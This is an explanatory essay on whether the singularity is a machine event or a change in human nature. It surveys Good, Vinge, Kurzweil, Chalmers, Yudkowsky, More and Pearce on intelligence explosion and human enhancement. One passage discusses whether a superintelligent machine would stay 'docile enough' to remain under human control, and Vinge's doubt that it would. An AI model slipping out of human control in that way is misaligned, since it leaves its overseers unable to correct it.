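# Is the Singularity a Technological Event or a Change in Human Nature?

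## What the words singularity and human nature mean in this dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. Writers on the subject roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about what would cause the singularity and whether the people who live through it would have to differ from people now. For some, it begins when machines start to improve themselves, which a single team might set off while everyone else carries on as usual. Others expect it to happen when technology enlarges people's minds or joins them to computers. Still others look for it in the way a whole society lives, and a number of scholars regard the idea as a religious hope expressed in technical terms.

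Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from two terms in the question. "Singularity" has changed meaning several times since the 1950s, and "human nature" covers things that have little to do with one another.

### The history of the word

The word singularity comes from mathematics, where it means a point near which a quantity grows past every finite bound, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists then adopted it for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend and fellow mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which together seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human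 affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

Ulam mentions both technology and the way people live in his sentence, but does not present either as the cause of the other. He was summarizing a talk, so the wording may not be von Neumann's. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the article as "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. Any single word in the sentence is therefore weak evidence.

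The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each generation of machines builds a more capable successor. After building the first one, people would not need to invent anything else. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen before 2000.

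Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, joined Good's mechanism to Ulam's word. In a 1983 magazine piece, which the futurist David Wood quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and added that it would matter little whether the new intelligence ran on silicon or DNA. At a NASA symposium ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the cause as the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence and named four routes to it:

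- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, so Vinge expected the breakthrough within thirty years. Because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window remain.

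Only the first of the four routes leaves people out. Vinge calls the alternative intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellectual ability with tools, networks, implants or biology instead of building a separate mind. The network route is hard to classify because its users are part of the superhuman entity even though nobody has altered them individually.

Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He also thought superhumanity had to mean more than speed. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. The "strong" kind would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's. Vinge's definition requires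 a greater mind to exist but leaves open whose mind it is.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the transformation of human life part of the definition. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He also gives up the mathematical picture of a curve that goes to infinity. Growth rates stay finite, he writes, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. It follows that people whose thinking had sped up along with their technology would notice no break. When he quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, he replaces the words "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis, which is a strange omission because his own definition depends on such changes.

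### Schools and scenarios

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many uses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained of "Singularity paste". In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he distinguished three schools of thought and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

*Accelerating Change*, Kurzweil's school, holds that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while technological change feeds on itself. The school's strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

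Vinge's *Event Horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on human intelligence. In the strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind's choices would require being at least as smart.

*Intelligence Explosion*, a view Yudkowsky holds and traces to Good, rests on a feedback loop in which intelligence makes technology and some of that technology raises intelligence. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Superintelligence here means a mind far beyond the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. If each improvement triggered an average of 0.9 others,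 one improvement would lead to about ten in all and the process would die out. If the average were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would bring more than a hundred.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's hardware trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the second school, which holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the third, which expects progress to depart from those trends and run at the speed of electronics.

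The argument about feedback leaves open whether people must change, because the minds being improved could be human. Yudkowsky illustrated the intelligence explosion with people who have brain-computer interfaces and would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that mostly uses "singularity" in this sense, also allows for an explosion through genetically altered humans.

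In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the philosophers and computer scientists Eden, Steinhart and colleagues define the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change civilization, "and perhaps even human nature itself", before the middle of this century. They distinguish two scenarios. In the first, software minds improve themselves in ever faster cycles until they become artificial superintelligence. The second comes from transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their present limits. In this scenario, enhancement, above all of the intellect, produces a posthuman race, meaning descendants or creations of humans who have overcome ageing and disease and whose capacities lie well outside the human range. The contributors who take up this scenario disagree about what a posthuman would be made of. David Pearce expects a biological core to remain,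 while others foresee whole brain emulations, which are working copies of particular brains that run on computers.

This division is clearer than Vinge's list and fits the question of human nature better. Its weakness is that Vinge falls under the machine scenario, although three of his four routes involve people.

Academic usage has since tended to focus on machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "technological singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, which in their account leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), a critic of the singularity hypothesis, likewise describes it as starting with artificial agents that improve their own intelligence and ending in a discontinuity, after which human fate depends largely on how people interact with those agents. Both definitions leave out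 human enhancement, so an objection to the singularity in this sense may be sound without affecting Kurzweil's expectations.

### Three senses of human nature

Sometimes "human nature" means people's bodily and mental capacities. Kurzweil has these in mind when he complains that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits, and that the body is frail and needs a lot of maintenance. He writes that the Singularity will let people go beyond both limits.

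Human nature can also mean motives and morals. Just before the famous sentence about a singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change". In that forecast, people come to want different things without their brains getting any faster.

Human nature can also mean a shared way of life, which Ulam called the "mode of human life". Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. A person who lost their work this way would live very differently but have the same brain and perhaps the same desires as before.

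A change in one sense need not bring a change in another. In a revised version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly and greater intelligence alone would not undo that. A mind built from nothing, he thought, might be kinder. He was worried that people's capacities would change without their motives changing too. Kurzweil finds a similar gap reassuring. He argues that the world after the Singularity will still be human, because humans are by nature the species that seeks to reach beyond its limits, and that drive will persist. In his future, human nature changes almost beyond recognition in the first sense but stays the same in the sense he cares about, so two readers could correctly quote the same chapter in support of opposite answers.

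### Trigger, constituent and consequence

A second ambiguity is how the change in people relates to the singularity. The change may cause the singularity, be part of what the word "singularity" means, or result from the singularity.

Good (1962) gives a clear example of a trigger in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his better-known paper. He considers the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. In that case, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might even find a way past the machines' ceiling. He thinks it more likely that no ceiling exists.

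*The Singularity Is Near*, by Ray Kurzweil, is the obvious text for the view that a change in people is part of the Singularity itself. It describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, and the book's question-and-answer page again makes "an intimate merger" the end result. Read strictly, this means that no advance in machines would amount to a Singularity if people stayed apart from them. Kurzweil is not always strict, however, and also writes that the Singularity "has many faces".

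In his 1965 paper, Good treats human change as a consequence of the intelligence explosion, which he expects to transform society in ways nobody can imagine. Vinge goes further and places the start of the "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or possibly within a day or two. He treats human change as one possible trigger of the singularity and as a likely consequence of it, but his definition requires only that some superhuman mind exist.

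Suppose that a laboratory of ordinary people builds a machine that redesigns itself into a superintelligence, and that the machine then does not change anyone's body, wishes or daily life. The singularity has happened by Vinge's definition, and also by Thorstad's if human fate now depends on dealings with the machine. It has not happened by Kurzweil's, because human life has not been transformed. The three could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened. Evidence could still help answer whether unenhanced people could build such a machine, and whether human life would in fact stay the same once they had.

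Many exchanges about the singularity confuse its definition, its causes and its consequences. A critic who objects that a singularity without changed people is no singularity is proposing a definition, not giving a reason to doubt what AI labs can do. Showing that AI research gets along well without brain implants refutes only the claim that implants must come first, so it does not refute Kurzweil. Some people also mistake a consequence for a trigger, moving from "it would change human nature" to "human nature must change before it can happen". Even the careful phrase of Eden and colleagues, "perhaps even human nature itself", does not specify which of the three senses of human nature it means or which of the three relations the change has to the event, so it could stand for nine different claims.

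The table gives the four main positions in their usual form. Individual writers cross the lines, Vinge more than most.

| Position | What changes | Who takes part | Human change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines make the singularity | The intelligence of machines | Possibly one small team | A consequence, if it comes at all |
| People must become more than human | Bodily and mental capacities | Those who enhance themselves or merge with AI | A trigger (amplification) or a constituent (merger) |
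| The whole of society changes | The shared way of life | Most people, through work and institutions | A constituent, and for some a trigger too |
| The singularity is a modern story of salvation | What people hope for and believe | Those who spread the story and those who accept it | A constituent of the promise, whether or not anything happens |

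## The case that machines make the singularity and people need not change

On the simplest account of the singularity, ordinary people have one job. They must build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, and afterwards they can stay as they are in body, motives and way of life. The core of this account is Good's 1965 argument about the ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes every human at everything, machine design included. From there the explosion follows in three steps:

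1. The ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could.
2. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. So it could design a machine better than itself.
3. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each of its successors.

The second step, which Good left implicit, is the only one in which people do anything. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) made it explicit in *The Singularity*.

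An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than humans at everything, including design, so the first improvement is guaranteed. The argument is still harder than it looks, because the definition does not settle how large the later improvements are, or whether they shrink from one generation to the next. The definition is also stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that designed other machines brilliantly but wrote poor poetry would still start the process. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), from the research nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, sets a lower threshold: the point where machines surpass people's ability to design AI.

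Good claims that people would need to invent nothing more, provided the machine is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes Good. Vinge quotes it but is unconvinced, writing that the machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The condition greatly affects what becomes of people after an intelligence explosion, but not whether one starts, since a disobedient machine can design successors too.

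### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated Good's reasoning so that an opponent has to say which part is false. In his terms, AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, all on the assumption that no "defeater" intervenes:

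1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive in the end, after the sum of these three delays.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

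Chalmers bases his case for the first premise on the fact that human-level intelligence already exists. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to get similar behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Some philosophers object that an artificial copy might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had either.

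The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because past a certain accuracy, improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. Emulations on fast hardware could still help researchers find an extendible method. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look much more promising, because engineers can keep improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process.

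This contrast is probably the best reason to expect the singularity to come from machines. People have been the smartest minds on Earth for tens of thousands of years without runaway growth in their own intelligence. If Chalmers is right about extendible methods, the reason may be how new people are made, and a different kind of mind would not face the same obstacle.

The third premise is the most important. Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. If every system that is at least δ more intelligent than its creator can create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial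 one in the argument.

Suppose that AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Each generation improves on the last in both cases, so knowing that AI systems can help build better AI systems is not enough to determine which case applies.

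Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is plausible, at least on an intuitive scale of intelligence, though he concedes that the argument would almost certainly fail on a logarithmic one. He points out that fairly small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it only compares humans, so it is little evidence about designers far above the human range. Chalmers's better point is that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to get from AI+ to AI++.

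Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some capacity G, such as programming ability, where a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G than its own. It also needs a second capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. Both then explode unless something prevents it. But the link between G and H could be weak. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the capacity for science would rise with design ability than that the capacity for happiness would, and he expects some measures of intelligence to correlate poorly with wisdom. So an explosion could greatly increase the ability to invent without increasing other things people value.

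Chalmers's argument allows for people to become the superhuman minds. He stipulates that a person with brain implants counts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be an AI+ and could find further enhancements. But he suspects that brains with a biological core are "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. On that view, enhanced people could start the explosion, but for it to continue they would have to stop relying on biology or hand the work to other systems.

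### Why ordinary people drop out of the definition

Vinge's statement that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" requires the most capable mind to be superhuman but doesn't require the average person to change. He writes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. He expects a similar jump once technology creates minds that run such simulations much faster. On this view, the pace of invention depends on the fastest inventors, and the results affect everyone else.

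Ordinary life could change hugely without meeting this condition. Vinge expected that a future without superhuman intellect would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described hardware that stops improving because nobody can automate its design. People would probably see that period as a golden age, but he regarded it as an end of progress. Their lives might be unrecognizable to someone from 1993, yet no Singularity would have occurred. Conversely, the decisive event could occur in one laboratory and surprise even the people working there, who might have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

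Human motives still affect whether anyone builds such a machine. Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely obstacle to an explosion: people may not want to create AI, may stop others from doing so, or may build AI+ systems that are not disposed to create successors. Vinge argued that prevention was hopeless because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. He called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of "humans' natural competitiveness" and the possibilities of technology. His argument therefore relies on this part of human nature staying as it is, because the Singularity would be easier to stop if people became much less competitive.

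*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) states the machine view bluntly. It defines a Singularitarian as someone who works to bring about greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and one of the four principles in the definition is Ultratechnology. Yudkowsky distinguishes technology, which people use by pressing a button, from magic, which they use by chanting a spell, and he calls the Singularity "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He considers it a natural event that occurs if people cause it, not because history or morality requires it.

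Yudkowsky concluded from this that greater-than-human intelligence must involve better hardware, "not just a new personal philosophy". A brilliant idea does not count either, because people cannot produce one by pushing a button. He mainly wanted to keep prophecies and rituals out of the concept, and he did not object to Singularitarians with religious motives as long as their beliefs did not affect the engineering. But the principle also rules out moral improvement, political reform and new ways of living as forms of the Singularity, however much they might change people.

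The principle does not rule out changing the brain. Yudkowsky's examples of serious button-pushing are artificial intelligence, "neurohacking" and interfaces between neurons and computers. Of the three senses of human nature, a technological change in people's mental capacities counts as a possible trigger under the principle, but a change in their motives or their shared way of life does not. Chalmers, by contrast, includes education among the possible ways of enhancing a brain, and a better education would probably fail Yudkowsky's test.

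The demand for better hardware also fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's own plans. A computer is different hardware from a brain, but he expected the machine to gain much of its intelligence by rewriting its program. If a rewritten program can make a computer superhuman, then not all such gains come from better hardware. The principle works better as a rule for using the word than as an explanation of where intelligence comes from.

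### From an industry to a private team

A definition that requires no change in people still leaves open how many people have to do the work. Yudkowsky gave two answers within about a year. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), released in January 2000, gave the first. It proposed building a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time for the next redesign. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology, the construction of devices at the scale of molecules, would produce weapons capable of wiping out humanity.

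He thought a private effort would probably be too slow. A real mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so the work had to be spread "across the shoulders of a planet". Volunteers would help write the core program as open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Companies would adopt it because it could find bugs and reduce the cost of writing software. As an industry grew up around the program, researchers would receive the industry's improvements and eventually use them to build the seed AI.

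The organization at the centre of all this would be small. Yudkowsky expected a Singularity Institute to start with one or two full-time developers and to grow to a couple of dozen people, including researchers and public relations staff, once it had a major sponsor. He linked its plans to its income:

- With $100,000 to $1 million it could employ at least two developers, one for a new programming language and Yudkowsky himself for the AI.
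- With about $10 million it could afford development teams and professional writers.
- With $100 million to $1 billion or more it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity".

He thought a couple of dozen staff could probably succeed too, given unlimited time, but perhaps not by 2010. Two programmers alone were unlikely to succeed. These figures exclude the volunteers and companies that were supposed to do much of the work.

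The institute opened in July 2000. In a note at the head of the document, which he last revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer intended to develop its software openly, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the institute could still fall back on starting an industry.

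In a little over a year, he had cut his estimate of the workforce from an industry to a team. The estimate changed because his theory of how hard it is to design a mind had changed, not because he had built a seed AI. Neither figure is good evidence of how many people it would take, and no one had built a seed AI by the end of 2010.

Neither version, however, requires human nature to change. The people in the planned industry would have written, sold and used software with the brains they already had. Yudkowsky expected AI to put enormous stress on the economy, and he wanted to speed up uses, such as teaching, that might help people adapt. He treated disruption to the way people live as a side effect to be managed. He also doubted that it would matter whether a grown-up superhuman mind had begun as "a baby human or a baby AI".

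He gave his reasons for expecting AI before human enhancement in an appendix on "navigation", his term for choosing between possible futures. He estimated when each technology would arrive, assuming that work continued at its current pace and that none of the other technologies arrived first to speed it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimated date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | About 2010, or earlier |
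| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that link the brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading of human brains | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's dates put the re-engineered adults five years before AI and the headbands in the same year, so his argument depends on how much money and effort could shorten each wait. AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, he wrote, so a determined project might bring it forward from 2020 to 2010 or sooner. Uploading was twenty years further off and considerably harder to speed up, which made beating nanotechnology "basically impossible." This is a reasonable case against waiting for uploads but a weaker one against less ambitious kinds of enhancement. Yudkowsky did not explain where most of his dates came from.

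He also considered human enhancement as a fallback. If nanotechnology arrived first, one of his emergency options was to attach tiny devices to a person's neurons, hoping this would enable them to write a seed AI or otherwise rescue humanity. In that scenario, a change in human capacities would lead to the machine that triggers the singularity. He later supported human enhancement much more strongly.

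### More's objection to a quick jump

The case for machines usually includes the claim that human-level AI will soon lead to AI far beyond that level. *The Plan to Singularity* takes this claim further than Chalmers does. Yudkowsky hoped and guessed that there was very little chance of ending up with an AI that was only equal to a human. He argued that a program near the human level could make its own design more efficient, which would make it more intelligent and let it improve the design again. He also expected programming ability to jump sharply once AI reached human-level intelligence, because modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals were. That comparison is hard to take as evidence, since Neanderthals never had the chance to program.

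In 1998, Max More, a philosopher and an early leader of the transhumanist movement, challenged the idea of a quick jump beyond human-level AI. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. But he pointed out that the scientists who study thinking already have human-level minds, and they have not managed to raise human intelligence. He saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better. An AI might think much faster than one person, but people can get a similar benefit by dividing a research problem among many colleagues. Even very fast thinkers would have to wait for the results of experiments and work with slower minds. More concluded that speed would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about what intelligence is, and that large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

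The usual reply is that an AI has advantages over a human scientist of equal ability. A draft article in the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists three, which differ in strength: an AI could think faster, expand onto new hardware and improve itself repeatedly.

Speed is the easiest to calculate. Chalmers describes an argument that he credits to a 1985 publication by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once AIs at human speed take over that work, the next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the doublings after that take one year, six months, three months and so on. The times add up to four years, although physical limits would stop the doubling before speed became infinite. Most of this is consistent with More's view. He agreed that faster minds would probably follow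 easily from human-level ones, but he denied that faster minds are better, citing Vinge's own example of the fast-thinking dog. He was also right that thinking faster does not make an experiment finish sooner.

Part of More's point about colleagues is weaker for AIs because programs can be copied. A human research community has to train each new member for decades, whereas a program can run on as many computers as its owners can afford, with every copy as skilled as the original from the start. More accepted that millions of fast AIs working together would make impressively rapid progress. He still did not expect a radical break, because a million copies of a mind may all lack the same idea.

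The strongest reply is that code can be edited, while human scientists trying to improve themselves have had to work on a brain that they did not design, cannot rewrite and only partly understand. Their failure may show that the brain is hard to modify, and it may have little bearing on whether human-level minds can improve a program. Chalmers expects a directly programmed AI to be improvable in several respects, as nearly every program has been. More's own concession also weakens his objection. If people succeed in building human-level AI, human-level minds will have raised machine intelligence from nothing to their own level. Progress might stop there, but Chalmers finds it implausible that the limit on what people can create lies at exactly that point.

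The replies weaken More's reason for expecting a long delay, but they don't show that the jump would take only days. How long it takes still depends on whether the gains from each generation hold up and how much of the work has to wait for things to happen in the outside world. More and Chalmers both allow that it could take decades, so they disagree less about timing than they first appear to. A slow rise would give people time to alter their minds or their societies, but the singularity would not depend on their doing so, because the machines would keep improving either way.

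## The case that people themselves must become more than human

On the machine view, people have one task to complete and may then stay as they are. Another line of thought, about as old as Good's, starts from the person who uses the machine. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would think as no brain had before. He conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a plan for augmenting human intellect, which he defined as increasing a person's ability "to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to solve it (quoted in The Amplified Human Spirit's *You Were Never Meant to Be Replaced*). Both men had in mind better displays, programs and working methods, which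 would leave the brain as it was.

Later writers went further. Some treat human change as a cause of the singularity or, like Kurzweil, as part of it. Others see merging with machines as the best outcome people can hope for, whatever causes the singularity.

### Building on the brain

Vinge gave the classic argument for starting with people. He thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He assumed that AI researchers would have to work out what people really are and then reproduce all of it in machines. Someone who amplifies a person can keep what already works and add to it. He also mentioned possible precedents in biology, such as the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals.

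Vinge believed intelligence amplification was already happening in 1993, though most people developing it didn't recognize it as such. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments that admitted human-computer teams, and decision software that took guidance from users as well as advising them.

Vinge described amplifying intelligence as easy with tools outside the body but very hard once it has to change the brain. A link into the brain that carried 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, and one into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the optic nerve link would require a detailed map of the visual system and a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding to the brain's existing paths as well would make the problem "vastly more intractable". Vinge therefore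 suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow with the connection in place.

The brain may also be hard to improve. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, gives one reason in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). According to what he calls Algernon's law, if evolution could have made some change to human brains but didn't, the change either makes no difference to reproductive success or reduces it. So if intelligence helps people to reproduce, a change that raises intelligence must have some drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

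Engineers might get around this law by finding designs that evolution could not, or by selecting for intelligence more strongly than evolution did. A reader's comment on the *Overview* adds that evolution takes time, so it may not yet have made every possible improvement. A change could also make someone a better scientist even if it left them with fewer children. The law does not rule out amplification, but it suggests that easy improvements are rare.

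Vinge's comparison with AI has a different weakness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare enhanced people to cyborg horses in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In principle, someone could build a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car, but nobody could have built one with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start.

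They use the comparison between horses and cars to argue that enhanced people could not compete with a superintelligence, but it also applies to Vinge's premise. Evolution had solved the hard problems of running when it produced the horse, and car makers did not need those solutions. AI companies have likewise produced capable systems by training networks on data, without first working out what people are. Vinge was right that enhancement starts from a high level, but that doesn't tell us how far it can go. Chalmers raised this doubt about minds with a biological core.

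### Merging with machines

Kurzweil does not choose between AI and amplification, because he expects the two to join. He described the process in a 2006 magazine article that drew on *The Singularity Is Near* and appeared with replies in Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. His timetable was as follows:

- **By 2020**, society feels the full effects of the genetic revolution, which lets people reprogram their biology against disease and ageing.
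- **Around 2025**, the most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology arrive.
- **In 2029**, engineers achieve strong AI, which he defines as computer thinking that exceeds human thinking.
- **Around 2030**, robots too small to see travel through the bloodstream into the brain and communicate with its neurons. They add fast virtual connections to the brain's 100 trillion slow ones, and link it wirelessly to AI and to other brains.
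- **At the end of the 2030s**, AI begins to upstage human intelligence, and people move beyond the basic architecture of the brain.
- **By the mid-2040s**, nonbiological intelligence vastly exceeds biological intelligence.

Later still, people live as software and keep backup copies of themselves.

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and all human brains together perform 10^26, and he expects genetic engineering to make no appreciable difference to either number. Computers have no such limit. He claims that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so he expects roughly a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. *The Singularity Is Near* dates the Singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful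 than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045 and promises people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The billion compares all new machines with all people, while the millions refer to what one person would gain by merging with machines. Both figures measure computation, and insight need not increase in proportion to it.

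The merger also becomes lopsided. If the machine part of someone's mind starts out equal to the brain and doubles in power every year, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years. Kurzweil accepts that people would become more "machine" than "human" in the literal sense. He replies that nonbiological intelligence should still count as human, because it comes from a human-machine civilization and will take the human brain as part of its model. This is too generous, because by the same reasoning an AI that nobody had connected to a brain could count as human too. The "merger" could then take place without any person joining with a machine.

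In replies that Tucker published with the article, two people questioned the timetable. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, foresaw nothing that would take human biology beyond its natural limits. He thought that by the time people could improve it substantially, they would probably have more interesting technology to turn to. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, expected AI to arrive well before the brain scans on which Kurzweil wanted to model it. An AI modeled on the brain might have human values built in, but Hall feared that companies would find a shortcut without that safeguard, because they already relied on algorithms that no manager understood.

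So far, Hall's order looks more likely than Kurzweil's. By the end of 2025, nobody had built machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, while AI had advanced quickly. Kurzweil allowed that strong AI might come first and solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology. In that case, unenhanced people would build the AI, and the AI would make the merger possible. Kurzweil could still say that the Singularity consists of the merger, even though AI would have brought it about.

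### Rewriting the genome

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce thinks that people can start an intelligence explosion in their own bodies. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, considers two ways of doing it with genes. Parents could choose or edit the genes of their children, but each round would take a human generation. He expects the gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he considers too slow for a singularity. The quicker way is for adults to edit the genes in their own cells, in a repeating cycle:

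1. A "biohacker" uses narrow AI, meaning software that is good at a limited task, to simulate what a genetic change would do.
2. The biohacker adjusts the change, simulates it again and then makes the edit.
3. The edit improves the biohacker's thinking, which helps with the design of the next edit.

People would begin by editing single genes and work up to hundreds. Only a small fraction would need to understand the raw genetic code, because the rest could use editing programs with simple interfaces.

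Pearce's own example shows how hard this would be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B, and the mice learned better but also seemed to feel more pain. This result fits Algernon's law well, since the improvement came with a drawback. People who tried the same enhancement might compensate by altering SCN9A, a gene that regulates pain sensitivity. Pearce admits that the factors to consider "soon snowball" and counts on software to keep track of them.

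Time is a bigger problem. Pearce concedes that controlled trials in humans would take decades and that most proposals would not get past an ethics committee, so he expects people to experiment on themselves. That would avoid the committee, but they would still have to wait to see what an edit had done to them. Only simulation could shorten the wait, but reliably predicting how a new genome would change someone's thinking would require a very detailed model of the brain, and computers that could run one might well start a machine intelligence explosion first. Pearce also asserts, without deriving it, that the rewrites will grow exponentially. If each edit made the next one harder to find, the gains would shrink from round to round, as in the case where Chalmers's argument fails.

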